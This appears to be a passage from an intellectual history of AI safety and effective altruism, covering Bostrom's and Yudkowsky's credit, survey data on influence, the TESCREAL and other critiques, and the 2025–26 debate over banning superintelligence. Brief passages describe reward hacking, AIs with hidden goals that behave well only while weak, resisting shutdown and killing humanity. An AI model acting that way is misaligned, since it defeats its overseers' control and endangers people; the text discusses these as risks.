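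Yudkowsky has described the relationship differently elsewhere. In an online argument when his institute still had its old name, he told an academic critic that, apart from Bostrom and his colleagues, he knew of no other academics who had tried to consider his arguments. He also said that, as far as he knew, Bostrom did not particularly disagree with him. He was explaining whom he still had to answer, not writing a history, but the remark suggests that he saw Bostrom as a competent reader of his arguments rather than their source.

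### Bostrom on FHI and effective altruism

Bostrom writes on his website that his institute, FHI, "helped incubate the AI safety research field", as well as the existential risk and rationalist communities and the effective altruism movement. He wrote this before FHI closed and later added a note about the closure, but he already thought that the institute had basically served its purpose. He also complained that the local faculty bureaucracy had become "increasingly stifling".

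Bostrom founded FHI and was writing what amounts to its obituary, so he had reason to be generous to it. His claim is strongest for existential risk, although he had worked out that concept before FHI existed. It is reasonable for effective altruism, since Ord worked at FHI and the movement adopted the institute's main long-term argument. For the rationalists, it depends on how broadly one interprets "helped", since FHI supported Overcoming Bias but contributed little directly to LessWrong.

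In this statement Bostrom treats effective altruism as something his institute helped to start, but does not say that he belongs to it. Effective altruists have been more willing to count him as a member. In October 2014, three months after *Superintelligence* came out, a writer on the EA Forum who had little connection with FHI or MIRI described him as representing the side of the movement concerned with existential risk and AI.

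Bostrom's proposal for a moral parliament and his 1998 remark about survival do not read like the work of a committed utilitarian, although people often take him for one because "Astronomical Waste" adds up welfare across enormous numbers of people. Someone who follows the proposal will usually not act on utilitarianism alone. The remark fits utilitarianism even less well, because a strict utilitarian would have no grounds for preferring human survival if it made the world slightly worse. Bostrom was 25 when he made the remark, however, and may have changed his mind.

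### The EA Forum dispute over *Superintelligence*

Effective altruists have disagreed about Bostrom's originality. In one exchange on the EA Forum, a participant called *Superintelligence* "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". Another replied that this had the history wrong and that at least some of the main ideas "came to Eliezer from Nick", citing the December 1998 message in which Bostrom denied that high intelligence guarantees moral motives.

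The replier also cited the same thread on timing, where Bostrom wanted people to weigh the 150,000 deaths a day against all the minds that had died or might yet live. The replier saw this as an early hint of "Astronomical Waste". Yudkowsky, too, cared more about the probability of success than about delay. The replier guessed that many of the book's big ideas were Bostrom's own, but did not credit him with all of them.

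The reply is right about what Bostrom wrote in 1998, but "came to Eliezer from Nick" also implies that Bostrom influenced Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky heard the argument, rejected it, and by his own account reached a similar conclusion four years later through a story about a physical effect. The remarks about timing are even weaker evidence that either man taught the other. In that conversation, both saw that a better chance of success could be worth a long wait, but they disagreed about whether waiting would improve the chance.

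A third participant defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. This reader found many terms and arguments from the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in the book's fourth chapter, which covers how fast an intelligence explosion might go. One was the "resource overhang", a stock of something useful, such as computing power, that a machine could exploit as soon as it became capable enough. The reader had assumed that Bostrom invented such terms and was surprised to find them defined in the older posts.

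Shared vocabulary is better evidence of borrowing than a shared idea, because two people can easily have the same idea but seldom coin the same phrase for it. This point therefore supports crediting Yudkowsky, though only for one chapter. It also shows how credit can go to the wrong person, because readers who meet a term in a bestseller will naturally credit its author, even when the author never claimed to have coined it.

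The joke about serial numbers unfairly implies that Bostrom concealed where his ideas came from. Five years before the book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future and what that future would be, and he cited Yudkowsky for the point.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Elon Musk tweeted in August 2014 that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the following March in a public conversation with Robin Li, head of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Ough quotes Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as calling it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI. Ough also reports that Derek Parfit, Bostrom's former landlord, was said to have considered the book important, and that Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee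 on the dangers of future technologies in October 2015.

Musk's support brought money to the field, but Ough adds that opponents later used his enthusiasm against FHI. In December 2015, Musk, Altman and others responded to the danger by founding OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to build advanced AI, which Bostrom had not urged them to do.

This praise shows how far the book reached, but it is little evidence of who had its ideas first. None of the three men was comparing Bostrom with Yudkowsky, and busy people tend to recommend the book that puts a case in one place. Altman later gave Yudkowsky backhanded credit, tweeting in February 2023 that he had interested many people in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then spent two decades warning people against building such a machine carelessly.

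Readers closer to the subject were more critical. In October 2014 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a critique of Bostrom's book, "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence". The EA Forum writer who had placed Bostrom inside the movement welcomed it because this side of effective altruism deserved more intelligent criticism. According to one reader, Rob Bensinger was preparing a reply to Davis for the blog of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. The institute evidently thought it should answer criticism of the book, which is hard to reconcile with any deep resentment over credit.

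### What people in longtermist work said in 2020

The few famous readers had their own reasons for speaking, but Open Philanthropy also asked a larger group about influence. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to know which efforts had helped such people so it could decide what to fund.

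Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people to take the survey whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, preferring those they had learned of fairly recently. Open Philanthropy describes these judgements as the best guesses of a small group and expects that it missed many suitable people. The survey also left out most people who had encountered these ideas but not stayed involved, so it mostly records success stories.

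Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and answered "How did this influence affect you?" for each. Rose measured influence in four ways.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see the list first? |
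|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things in their lives that had helped most | No |
| Mentions | Mentioned an item anywhere in their free answers | No |
| Impact points | Rated each item from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" | Yes |
| Top influences | Named up to three items that had helped most | Yes |

An item earned 1 impact point for each rating of "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for the equivalent harm ratings. Respondents could give the highest rating only three times. If two people said that Bostrom's writings had helped them a lot, and twenty said that Yudkowsky's had helped them slightly, each author would have 20 points. If a respondent gave one item two ratings, the average counted, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together came to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

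Seven items did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists; the Centre for Effective Altruism; local and university groups; FHI; and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Rose does not rank these seven. A second group scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. It included LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs rationality workshops.

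The survey results for Yudkowsky's writing differed from those for LessWrong, the forum he started, even though Rose combined the results for LessWrong before and after a new team took it over around 2017. The survey asked people to consider his writing and the forum separately, and to count the "Sequences", his long series of posts on rationality, as his own work. But many readers found those posts on LessWrong, and some probably could not say how much each had influenced them.

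No item on the list, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's works, received more than 10% of the impact points. An equal division among the 34 items would have given each about 3%. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents (under 8%) listed FHI among the top factors in their lives, which placed it fifth before any weighting. Only about half of the 867 factors people listed had any clear connection with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included supportive families and altruistic temperaments.

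Conversation also seems to have mattered more than reading. In Rose's comparison, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, writings 15% and discussion groups 10%. The 15% for writings covers the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Singer and everyone else. Rose bases this comparison on the top factors alone, so it is less reliable than the ranking of the leading items.

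### How far to trust the answers

Open Philanthropy's own score is the best reason for caution. It ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they wrote freely. The survey was not anonymous to the foundation, a likely funder for many of them, and Rose recommends mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's result. He also looked closely at 50 sets of answers and found that about a fifth of the people had contradicted themselves. They named one item as a top factor in their lives, then picked a different one from the list that they had not named before.

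Rose's preferred scores give more weight to people whose careers the foundation judged more valuable. This raised OpenAI's score considerably, because its employees had high weights and tended to credit their employer. A reader who doubts the foundation's view of which careers do good has reason to doubt the weighted scores too.

Rose classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. On average, these drew more negative reactions than the rest, even when their overall effect was strongly positive. There were exceptions, and he does not say how Yudkowsky's writings did on this measure. The true level of dislike may well be higher, because people the rationalists had driven away completely were unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

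Respondents also reported what had helped them, which is a different kind of influence from the disputed one between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They could hardly know where each author had got his ideas. Someone who learned about convergent subgoals from *Superintelligence* would credit Bostrom, although Yudkowsky had published the idea first, and someone who learned about existential risk on LessWrong would credit the forum for Bostrom's concept.

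### First encounters

Respondents also told Open Philanthropy how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas. The most common related ideas were rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. Respondents were about 21 on average when they first learned of any of these ideas, and the median year was 2015. Half of them therefore did so around or after the publication of *Superintelligence*, and their answers provide little evidence about who influenced Ord and MacAskill in 2009.

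The most common route was personal contact: someone the respondent knew played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). No single person introduced more than two respondents, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the movement was the personal following of one or two men, at least for newcomers of that period.

Surprisingly few respondents named Bostrom's work as their introduction. Rose noticed that school and university classes had introduced more people than Bostrom had, though they accounted for only 4% of respondents. The numbers are small, and a commenter calculated that the 4% could easily be anything from about 2% to nearly 8%. A few respondents also named a popular post about superintelligence on the blog *Wait But Why*, which drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

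Yudkowsky, unlike Bostrom, also reached people through a long fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Some respondents read it, went on to LessWrong and discovered effective altruism from there. Rose credited the novel rather than a friend who had only suggested reading it. This seems sensible, but another analyst could have counted such cases as personal contact, which would have made Yudkowsky look less important.

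Thirteen respondents, or 6%, described finding two sets of ideas separately and learning only later that they were connected. Often these were rationality and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. Rose had not asked about this and thinks the true share is much higher. These respondents are too few to show how common the experience was, but their accounts suggest that not everyone who valued both Yudkowsky and effective altruism reached one through the other.

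### Wider surveys of effective altruists

The research group Rethink Priorities ran the 2020 EA Survey, which had about ten times as many respondents. Anyone could take it. The announcement, *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), included a link for people to share and said that the main section took about 20 minutes. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and people strongly attached to the movement were probably the most likely to spend the time.

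Even so, personal contact was the most common introduction in both surveys, although rather more of Open Philanthropy's respondents named it. A somewhat larger share of them had also come through LessWrong or the Harry Potter novel, as one might expect since they were chosen for their interest in the long-term future. Podcasts had introduced about 7% of the EA Survey's respondents but only 2% of Open Philanthropy's. Rose attributes this difference to the invitation list, which left out most people who had joined very recently, after the philosopher and podcaster Sam Harris interviewed MacAskill in 2020.

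Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020: Community Information* also asked what had made people more or less likely to stay in the movement over the previous twelve months. Most respondents had not interacted significantly with most of the items listed, and personal contacts were the only item that had affected a majority. Personal contacts were also among the items respondents more often named as a bad influence on the good they could do.

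Another part of that survey, *EA Survey 2020: Cause Prioritization*, reports that the average rating of AI risk had risen since 2015, while that of global poverty had steadily fallen. This is weak evidence that Bostrom's book changed people's priorities, because the comparison begins a year after the book came out. The averages could also have changed without anybody being persuaded, if people who cared most about poverty left or stopped answering while longtermists joined.

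A later survey shows how much the choice of sample matters. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports on about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, whom the company AE Studio surveyed with two separate questionnaires. The 2020 EA Survey had found that the most engaged members favoured longtermist causes and the less engaged favoured more immediate ones. Berg replied that almost all the effective altruists in his sample were highly engaged, yet they were lukewarm about longtermism. Their guesses about what the community as a whole believed were closer to the 2020 result than to the views respondents gave as their own.

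## Histories and critiques by scholars and journalists

Half of the people in Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered these ideas around 2015 or later. Historians trace the ideas much further back, and some critics think this history discredits the people who hold them today.

### Histories that begin before the Extropians

Muehlhauser wrote a history of concern about AI in 2012, while he was running the Singularity Institute. He worked mostly from published texts and apologised for giving his colleague Yudkowsky more space than Hanson or Bostrom. He begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. His companion timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill all but one human.

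Muehlhauser's most useful find is a passage I. J. Good wrote in 1959, six years before the article people usually cite. Good described an "explosion" of machine intelligence and wrote that it could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in 1998 about whether to build such an aim into a machine, so Good had raised their question before either was born. Muehlhauser doesn't show that either of them had read the passage.

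While Bostrom was still writing *Superintelligence*, Muehlhauser expected the book to sum up a decade of published and unpublished research at his own institute and FHI, and to add new insights. Muehlhauser was well placed to know, so this gives Goertzel's view some support, although he was describing an unfinished book and credited both institutes. Because some of the research was unpublished, nobody can tell from publication dates what Bostrom took from drafts and conversations.

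Muehlhauser also credits Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* with an idea that Bostrom "would later call" differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But Bostrom put his paper on existential risk online in May 2001, about a month before Yudkowsky finished version 1.0. Yudkowsky had also circulated a draft, so establishing who described the idea first would require comparing the drafts.

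Muehlhauser called *Creating Friendly AI*, by his colleague Yudkowsky, brilliant but frustrating, because it was disorganised, used invented terms and cited hardly any of the relevant earlier work. One reader commented that Muehlhauser's history had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%.

Elise Bohan's doctoral thesis traces transhumanism from older hopes of human improvement and the theory of evolution, through the biologist Julian Huxley, to the organised movement of the late twentieth century. Because the Extropians come late in this history, it gives some support to the view that Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew on a shared tradition. A weakness of so long a history is that almost anyone who hoped for better human beings can count as a forerunner. Bohan is sympathetic to transhumanism and later worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

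Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who worked with FHI, argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that people came to see human extinction as a real and final loss only from the eighteenth century on, as they gave up the assumption that nature would never leave anything valuable permanently missing. Many philosophers had shared this assumption, which implied that if humans vanished here, they would reappear, or already existed on other worlds. Religious stories about the end of the world are far older, but in them the end usually completes a moral plan. Moynihan's evidence is what philosophers, scientists and novelists wrote, so his account covers educated Europeans much more than anyone else.

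In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres puts more weight on discoveries of new ways humanity could die out. In the 1850s physicists worked out that the universe would eventually run down. In the 1950s hydrogen bombs gave people a means of killing everybody, and researchers later showed that an asteroid impact could do so suddenly. Around 2000, writers began to fear technologies that did not exist yet. Torres places Leslie and Bostrom in this last period, which makes Bostrom's paper part of a wider change of mood as well as a product of the Extropians.

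The argument from the size of the future is also older than "Astronomical Waste". In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan supposed that humanity could last another ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. With roughly five billion people alive at a time and lives of about 100 years, a nuclear war that killed everyone would prevent 500 trillion people from ever existing. A year later Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills all of it. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because civilisation might otherwise last a very long time.

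Ord could have learned to care about extinction from Parfit, one of his doctoral supervisors, rather than from Bostrom, although he credits Bostrom with the concept of existential risk. Bostrom added to Parfit's argument in 2003 by considering the settlement of space and simulated people, and by comparing extinction with delay.

### How AI safety became a community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety come to share ideas. They examined four parts of the field: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed trained in information studies at Berkeley, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, and had known people in the field as a student. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she recalls that she and four colleagues at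 Princeton began in 2022 by studying the work that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was paying for. She wanted to know what so much money would do for a community that was close-knit but still on the edges of academia.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, concludes that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate how the community grows with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted by members of the same community. Such papers often skip peer review, so researchers can build on one another's work quickly.

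In her interviews Ahmed says that recruits mostly came from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Some told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Others came for the money. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to get out of a semester's teaching and never asked what ideas the donor hoped to promote.

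Open Philanthropy's survey supports her point about the importance of company, but it fits the imaginary student less well. Very few respondents named Bostrom's work as their introduction, so the book may do more to keep people involved than to recruit them.

The researchers started from the Future Fund, which existed to support longtermist projects, so its grants were bound to lead them to people with ties to longtermism and less likely to lead them to safety engineers without such ties. They also did not set out to study parallel communities in depth. Other academic fields have favourite books, prizes and friends who cite one another, and without a comparison it is hard to say how unusual this one is.

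In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) doubts how much the community achieves. He discusses an AI policy plan from a bipartisan group of US senators, which drew headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on guarding against risks. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. That shows how hard they are trying to influence Congress, but not whether they succeed.

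*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses Ahmed's findings about trust, reputation and the danger of uniform thinking to argue for stricter rules. Researchers would have to share their materials, make their claims easy to verify, and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check the work without trusting the people who did it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. FHI fits this criticism poorly because it spent more than 18 years inside a university.

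### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru are more critical of the community than Ahmed is. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring a sudden break in human history. Goertzel promotes a modern form of cosmism, whose followers hope that posthuman minds will spread through the universe and remake it. Torres belonged to this community for ten years and worked on AI safety. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, Torres explains that the story quickly gets messy because it involves so many long names.

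DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, states that the moral outlook motivating much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres draw on the leading figures' own writings, reporters' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the seven ideologies share ancestors and members, a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes, and the support of very rich people.

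Their paper came out in April 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, told Hendrix that contributors helped review one another's papers, so the two studies are not fully independent. Metcalf said reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, and that he and Burrell wanted to push back.

### Shared people and shared ideas

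The claim that the ideologies share people is the easiest to check. The nonprofit Globaia's simplified digest of the paper names leading figures for each ideology.

| Ideology | People named |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
| Extropianism | Max More, Tom Morrow, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
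| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
| Effective altruism | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

Five of the 18 people appear more than once, including Bostrom four times and Yudkowsky three. Without Bostrom, nobody on the list connects effective altruism or longtermism with the other five ideologies. The list understates the overlap, since Goertzel also took part in Extropian discussions and the digest lists MIRI under both longtermism and rationalism. Ough adds that Bostrom met fellow transhumanists in person as a student, as well as emailing them. But the list shows only a small core of busy people, much less than a single movement with thousands of members.

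Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the bundle a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. It can help explain how AI companies began. Torres argued to Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded it because they had absorbed the belief that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history. There is good evidence for the connection, since Legg had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him, and Hassabis spoke at FHI's 2011 conference.

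Torres goes further and says that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI. Muehlhauser's history counts against that claim, because it describes two people who thought about such machines without needing the Extropians' ideas. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would follow human-level AI, and guessed that within about ten years people could make ten thousand copies of the first such machine. The ideologies may explain why a few founders pursued AGI around 2010, when most researchers worked on narrower problems, but the ambition dates from the beginning of the field.

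The members of the supposed bundle also disagree on many points. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about how fast machines would improve, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed in 1998 about whether to build them soon. Gebru and Torres can answer that people who disagree about the danger may still want the same paradise. They also concede that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or are unaware of them, so their thesis about what drives the AI race as a whole cannot be used to infer what a particular engineer believes.

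Torres points out that longtermists often use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, so our own species could disappear without what they call human extinction. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he is concerned with intelligent life that originated on Earth and counts it as a disaster if people survive but can never become posthuman. Torres concludes that longtermists who use the word this way are "pro-extinctionists" in the ordinary sense of the term. That goes too far in Bostrom's case, because allowing for replacement in a definition is not the same as recommending it. In 1998 he was also arguing with Yudkowsky for the survival of the people then alive.

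### Shared guilt

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. According to Jaiswal, the first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. In Gebru and Torres's account, Julian Huxley connects the two. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

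Huxley's two roles are a matter of record, but the organised transhumanist movement dates from the late 1980s, thirty years after his essay. To establish influence, one would have to show that his ideas reached More or the other founders, and a shared word is only initial evidence of that. Intellectual ancestry also proves little about what people believe now. Galton, for example, helped to invent correlation and regression, but nobody thinks a statistician who uses them supports eugenics. Gebru and Torres could reply that regression has nothing to do with breeding better people, whereas transhumanists still want to improve human beings. That is a good reply, but it depends on what transhumanists want now rather than on the office Huxley held.

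Some of the evidence concerns more recent conduct. Globaia cites messages from 1996 in which Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and Bostrom's own email of that year belongs with this evidence. Globaia also points out that his 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, among the existential risks. But Bostrom dismissed the danger in the same paper, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He also mentioned that parents might soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, which would probably not reassure his critics.

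A stronger example comes from the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom considers selecting embryos as one way to make people more intelligent. Suppose a couple's embryos differ in predicted IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On average, the best of ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so choosing it gains

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

Selecting the best of 100 embryos gains about 19 IQ points, and ten times as many embryos bring much less than ten times the benefit. Ahmed said on Overthink that such passages are eugenicist thought experiments. Bostrom has said he favours leaving these choices to parents, so whether Ahmed is right depends on whether eugenics requires coercion. People may object to choosing children by predicted intelligence in either case.

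Globaia also describes a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for judging people's likely value to its cause. According to Cremer, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. The score favoured people working on AI over those working on poverty or climate change. A critic can object to this without mentioning Galton. But the people who designed the score are responsible for it, not a member of Giving What We Can who pays for malaria nets, even if an acronym groups them under the same letters.

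### Cremer and Kemp's "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Luke Kemp were both working in the field when they criticised it in "Democratising Risk", released in December 2021. She was at FHI and he was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They reviewed the literature and argued that the field's most influential framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the sum of welfare), three views that few people in the world hold together.

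They think the definition of existential risk builds these values into what looks like a neutral subject. Suppose a peaceful, healthy civilisation lasts for a million years on Earth and never develops advanced technology. Somebody who believes that humanity's potential lies among the stars could count this as an existential catastrophe, while many other people would call it a success. Estimating how likely this outcome is will not settle their disagreement about whether it is a catastrophe.

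Cremer and Kemp also worried about dangerous remedies. In 2019, for example, Bostrom discussed surveillance of everyone on Earth as something the world might need to survive if a future invention let almost anybody destroy a city. He did not urge governments to start building such a system, but Cremer and Kemp feared that officials could misuse this kind of reasoning. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, borrow methods from established work on disasters, and open policy recommendations to democratic judgement.

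People in the field have a good answer to part of this critique. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so one need not be a utilitarian or want to colonise space to oppose it. Ord had already made this kind of case in *The Precipice*. The answer works less well when preventing extinction competes with other good causes. If a donor gives up saving people today for a tiny reduction in risk, the justification depends mostly on assumptions about the size and value of the future, which Cremer and Kemp think too few people share.

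Citizens can decide how much risk they will accept, but a vote cannot establish whether a machine will resist being switched off. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk and urge people to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how society actually uses AI.

In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. Cremer thought this sort of openness was not enough. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she complains that people met criticism with praise and agreement but then did little about it, and that a party line increasingly shaped which ideas did well. She wrote this with hindsight, after FTX had collapsed, but her paper with Kemp came out nearly a year before the collapse.

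### When the origin of an idea matters

Rejecting an idea only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and accepting an argument because it comes from Oxford is the same mistake. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists could test the idea, and he was right.

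*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, without separating their contributions, and then to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned their worries into five technical problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a machine earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess might cover its camera. The origin of an idea matters least in cases like this, where researchers can test the claim directly, whatever they think of transhumanism.

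Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their history of these ideas. They argue that nobody can specify the tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no fixed list of tasks, and they conclude that people should build tools for defined purposes instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky began the discussion of general AI in their joint chapter with almost the same observation, but they inferred that engineers must check what the machine is trying to achieve. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, also attacks the content of these beliefs in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that much of the promised future in space is physically implausible. If he is right, the enormous populations in "Astronomical Waste" will never exist.

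The origins of a belief matter more when people have to rely on someone else's judgement. Suppose a competent judge is twice as likely to call a danger serious if it is real as if it is not, and a reader starts with odds of one to ten that it is real. If five judges independently call the danger serious, the odds are multiplied by 2⁵ = 32, to 32 to ten, or about 76%. If four of them are only repeating the fifth, the odds double, to two to ten, or about 17%. Ahmed's research helps to show how much of the agreement about AI risk might be repetition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped to create modern neural networks, began warning publicly about extinction in 2023. They had made their careers outside these communities, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another longtermist's would be, though Bostrom's arguments had been in print for years by then.

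Knowing where an idea came from can also suggest what its authors left out. Torres complained to Hendrix that the literature almost never includes Indigenous, Muslim, feminist or disabled people's perspectives on what the future should look like. If Torres is right, that is a reason to ask people with those perspectives and then judge whether their answers change the conclusion.

Critics deserve the same caution. Torres came up with the acronym while editing a series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, so a hostile reader might suspect that Torres reached the verdict before looking at the evidence. Torres is also a former insider who fell out with the movement. Neither fact makes the thesis wrong, and anyone can look up who belonged to which group or read the text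 under the heading about dysgenic pressures in Bostrom's paper.

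## What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and effective altruists advocate in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban superintelligence. Bostrom would move toward it quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Effective altruists who work on AI hold views across most of the range between them, and some work for the companies trying to build it. All of them share a common origin, but what they ask governments and companies to do shows how much they still agree better than their citations do, because people can keep citing the same books long after they stop wanting the same things.

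### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Engineers create a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the finished system will want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food because such food helped them leave descendants. People now enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise want things only loosely connected with helpfulness, and once powerful enough, it could get them without keeping people alive.

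They expect people to lose any conflict with such a machine, though nobody can say in advance how. They make much the same comparison with chess programs that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made in their joint chapter. Engineers also could not learn from a failure that killed everyone, as Bostrom had argued in 2002.

The comparison with evolution is open to doubt because engineers, unlike evolution, can test a model, retrain it and to some extent examine its workings. In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil considered how much to infer from the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Yudkowsky had already written in 2008 that a machine might behave well only while it was weak.

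The claim in the book's title also requires near certainty at every step. Suppose four steps each have an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened: training produces the wrong goals, nobody fixes them in time, the machine gains the upper hand, and it kills everyone. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is an appalling risk but far below the near certainty that the title claims.

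Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty would have no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with genetically engineered geniuses guiding the world through it. The plan is recognisably transhumanist, and differs from Yudkowsky's hopes of the 1990s mostly in that people would be improved before superintelligence is built. MIRI has worked towards a halt since 2024, when it began to prioritise persuading governments and the public over technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time.

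### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom inverts the book's title in his reply, arguing that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and those now alive will die within decades. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe, and compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery.

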